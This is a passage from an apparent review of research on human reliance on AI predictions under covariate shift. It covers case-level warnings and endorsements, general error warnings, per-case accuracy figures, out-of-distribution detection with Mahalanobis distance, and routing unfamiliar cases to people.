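In the second experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues added a warning to cases whose feature values made them outliers, added an endorsement to inliers, or used both messages. Warnings reduced the average deviation from the optimal prediction by 35%, endorsements by 28%, and the two together by 49%. The combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, perhaps because people who know that outliers carry a warning can infer that a case without one is an inlier.

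The messages helped people make different adjustments for different inputs, but much of the problem probably remained. If the 49% reduction applied to the gap in the first experiment, people who saw the mix of inputs would still be 24% to 41% further from the optimal prediction than people who saw one kind. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments.

A third experiment dealt with what the researchers call fringeliers, cases with features only slightly outside the range of the training data. A warning that is either on or off could be awkward for these cases. For example, the straight line fitted to y = x² between 0 and 1 is off by 0.28 at x = 1.1 and by 6.2 at x = 3. Both points lie outside the training range, but someone who made the same large correction at both would make the prediction at x = 1.1 worse. Warnings and endorsements still worked when the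 researchers included such cases.

### Warnings about AI in general

Telling people once that a model makes mistakes is much easier. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such a warning in three experiments. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells, and the correct diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same close split between the colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light. It was right when the proportions were reversed. The AI had no training data, so there was no covariate shift, but like a model under covariate shift, it was weak on one kind of case.

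In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, read that 80% were correct, or read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives participants' error rates on the two close splits while the AI was on.

| Experiment and group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right |
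|---|---|---|
| 1, no information | 29% | 5% |
| 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2, no warning | 30% | 6% |
| 2, general warning | 17% | 6% |
| 3, no warning | 35% | 3% |
| 3, general warning | 32% | 5% |
| 3, general warning but no AI advice | 4% | 13% |

In the first two experiments, people who read about the AI's errors followed its bad advice less and did about as well as others where its advice was good. They may have become better at spotting bad advice, or they may have trusted the AI less in general. This task makes it hard to tell which, because people working without the AI were right on about 97% of all the samples, compared with 83% for the AI, so participants would have lost little by ignoring it. They could also check each recommendation by looking at the picture. A loan officer can't check a prediction about repayment this way, and would lose more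 by distrusting a model that is usually right.

The benefit was also unreliable, as the same general warning made no significant difference in the third experiment while the AI was on. Both groups with AI advice made about twice as many errors overall as people without it. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had read the warning made errors on 15% of the samples that the AI used to get wrong, compared with 24% for people who had received its advice without the warning and 6% for those who had never had its advice. The difference between 15% and 24% was not significant.

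Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stating the error rate protects people better than stating the accuracy, but the difference between those two groups was not significant. The only groups that differed significantly were "20% wrong" and no information, and only in the second half of the samples with AI advice.

Participants who had no information about accuracy estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. Yet they followed its bad advice the most, even on the kind of sample it always got wrong.

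### Training and practice

In an experiment with 234 people, He, Bharos and Gadiraju found that debugging an AI system, which means examining its performance critically to find its faults, did not lead people to rely on it more appropriately. People relied on the system less afterwards, and the researchers suggest that seeing its weaknesses early may have put them off. Of the interventions discussed here, this is the clearest example of people relying less on a model without getting better at judging when to rely on it.

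Lessons in how machine learning works, such as the literacy interventions for laypeople that Chiang and Yin studied in 2022, could explain why a model may perform worse on cases unlike its training data. To use that knowledge, a person must recognise such a case, and a general lesson can't list the kinds of cases missing from a particular model's training data. A bank, for example, could tell its loan officers that its model was trained almost entirely on data from salaried applicants. That is closer to a warning about a kind of case than to general education, and it would probably be more useful.

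A general loss of trust may also persist after a model's advice improves. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an article from a research centre at Paderborn University, describes an experiment by Peters and Scharlau (2025) in which the quality of an AI's advice fell and later improved. People trusted the AI less as its advice got worse, and their trust did not return to its original level. If the same happened after a run of unfamiliar cases, people would keep rejecting good advice once familiar cases returned.

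### Figures for each prediction

A display can instead change from case to case. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, had 272 people judge whether Californians in census data earned more than $80,000. Each person made 40 judgements after ten practice ones and learned after each whether they had been right. Some worked alone, and the others saw predictions from a model that was right on 80% of the cases. Among those who saw predictions, one group saw nothing else, one also read that the model was 80% accurate, one also saw the model's confidence in each prediction, and one also saw its accuracy "for similar individuals".

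The researchers produced that last figure with a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups through a series of simple questions. They trained the tree to predict where the model would be wrong. The figure was the share of people in the same group whose income the model had classified correctly. The tree was only 66% accurate at telling the model's errors from its correct answers.

| What people saw | Average accuracy |
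|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% |
| Predictions only | 79.0% |
| Predictions and the overall 80% figure | 79.6% |
| Predictions and the model's confidence | 82.5% |
| Predictions and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the two groups with figures for each case did significantly better than people working alone. Their averages were also above the model's 80%, which suggests they combined its strengths with their own.

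By contrast, people who read the overall figure of "80%" as well as the predictions had higher odds of following the model than people who saw only the predictions. The odds were about a third higher for both right and wrong predictions, though the increase for wrong ones was not statistically significant. The figure therefore seems to have raised reliance whether or not the model was right, much as the debugging exercise lowered it.

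Behzad and colleagues showed people a figure for each case, either the model's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases. They chose the model's eight errors so that half came with a figure below 80%, which was a useful hint, and half with a figure above 80%, which was misleading. Compared with people who saw only predictions, people who saw either figure followed the wrong advice less often when the figure was low and more often when it was high. The researchers say that accuracy on similar cases helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than the model's confidence did, but the difference was not significant.

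This is worrying under covariate shift, because an accuracy figure based on familiar cases can easily be too high for an unfamiliar one. A decision tree puts every input into some group, however strange the input is. If researchers built such a tree from the defendants aged 25 and over in Liu and colleagues' experiment, it would group a 20-year-old with older defendants, and the accuracy shown for "similar individuals" would be the model's accuracy on those older defendants.

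A different approach is to describe in words how a model performs on particular subgroups. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people who were detecting fake reviews and classifying satellite images and birds. They found that such descriptions can make people working with an AI more accurate. But someone must first test the model on each subgroup, and under covariate shift, the subgroup that matters may not have any labeled examples yet.

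A system can flag unfamiliar inputs without those answers. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, had 130 people check a model that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. In each of five rounds, participants had 18 seconds to check 15 labels and correct any mistakes. Five labels were wrong, and all five had a yellow border indicating low confidence. For half the participants, the wrong labels were on cats and dogs, while for the rest they were on animals the model had no label for, such as squirrels.

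People who saw the other animals said they understood better how the model worked, but they were no more willing to rely on it. They took slightly less time over each correction, 9.1 seconds instead of 9.6, but corrected fewer of the five errors, an average of 4.25 compared with 4.57 for people who saw only cats and dogs. Harris and colleagues suggest that people became complacent because the model flagged strange pictures so dependably, but also say that such a small difference could be spurious.

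Everyone in this experiment saw flags, so the experiment can't show whether flags made people more discerning. It does show that people can miss errors even when all the errors, and only the errors, are flagged. Some participants also checked every unflagged picture because they didn't trust the model, which wasted the time that flags should save.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Attaching warnings to individual cases requires a way to decide which cases to flag. The simplest detector checks whether each feature lies within the range of the training data. It would miss an apartment with an unusual combination of features, such as one bedroom and two bathrooms, if the training data included other apartments with one bedroom and others with two bathrooms.

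A standard remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how features vary together. For two features it is

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are how far each feature lies from its average, in standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread), and r is the correlation between the features. Suppose that bedrooms and bathrooms have a correlation of 0.8. An apartment that is one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of about 1.1. An apartment that is one below on bedrooms and one above on bathrooms has a distance of about 3.2, although neither number is unusual by itself.

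Any such detector makes mistakes, and how far people should believe its warnings depends on what share of inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose it flags 80% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, 47% of its warnings are correct, but if 70% are unfamiliar, 95% are correct. People who learn early on that about half the warnings are false alarms may therefore still ignore them after unfamiliar inputs become common and most warnings are correct.

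A detector that misses some unfamiliar inputs could do more harm than no detector, because people may take the absence of a warning as reassurance and trust the model more on those inputs. An explicit endorsement would make this worse, as the misleadingly high figures did in the income experiment.

Even a correct warning can do harm if the model still outperforms the person on unfamiliar inputs, as it did on the short biographies in Liu and colleagues' experiment. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, people needed to make larger adjustments for outliers, so a warning pushed them in the right direction.

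### Sending unfamiliar cases to a person

A system can withhold a prediction instead of warning people about it, and leave them to decide the case. They then don't have to judge how far to trust the model, but they also lose any good advice it would have given. If the bank did this for every self-employed applicant and followed the model on the rest, the loan officer Ana would be as accurate as she can be, but Ben would lose 3.5 points of accuracy.

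Some researchers train the system to decide whether a person or an algorithm should handle each case. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) combines this kind of routing model with an algorithm meant to complement people, and extends the method to covariate shift. A routing rule learned from old cases may fail on new ones, so Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, use estimates of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant knowledge or data, to choose between ways of dividing the work. Their two methods outperformed existing ones in fraud detection tests.

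Withholding the prediction may do little harm in some tasks. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. But showing people the prediction was negligibly better than only dividing the cases. They attribute people's underuse of the AI's predictions more to overconfidence in their own judgement than to a lack of confidence in the AI. Because the policy depends on the AI's confidence, it would still let the AI decide unfamiliar cases where it is confident but wrong.

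Routing cases to people also takes more staff time as the shift grows. With the detector described above, the share of cases that go to a person would rise from 17% to 59% as unfamiliar inputs went from 10% to 70% of the total. A bank that had hired enough loan officers for the first mix would need more than three times as much of their time, or would have to let the model decide some of the cases least like its training data.
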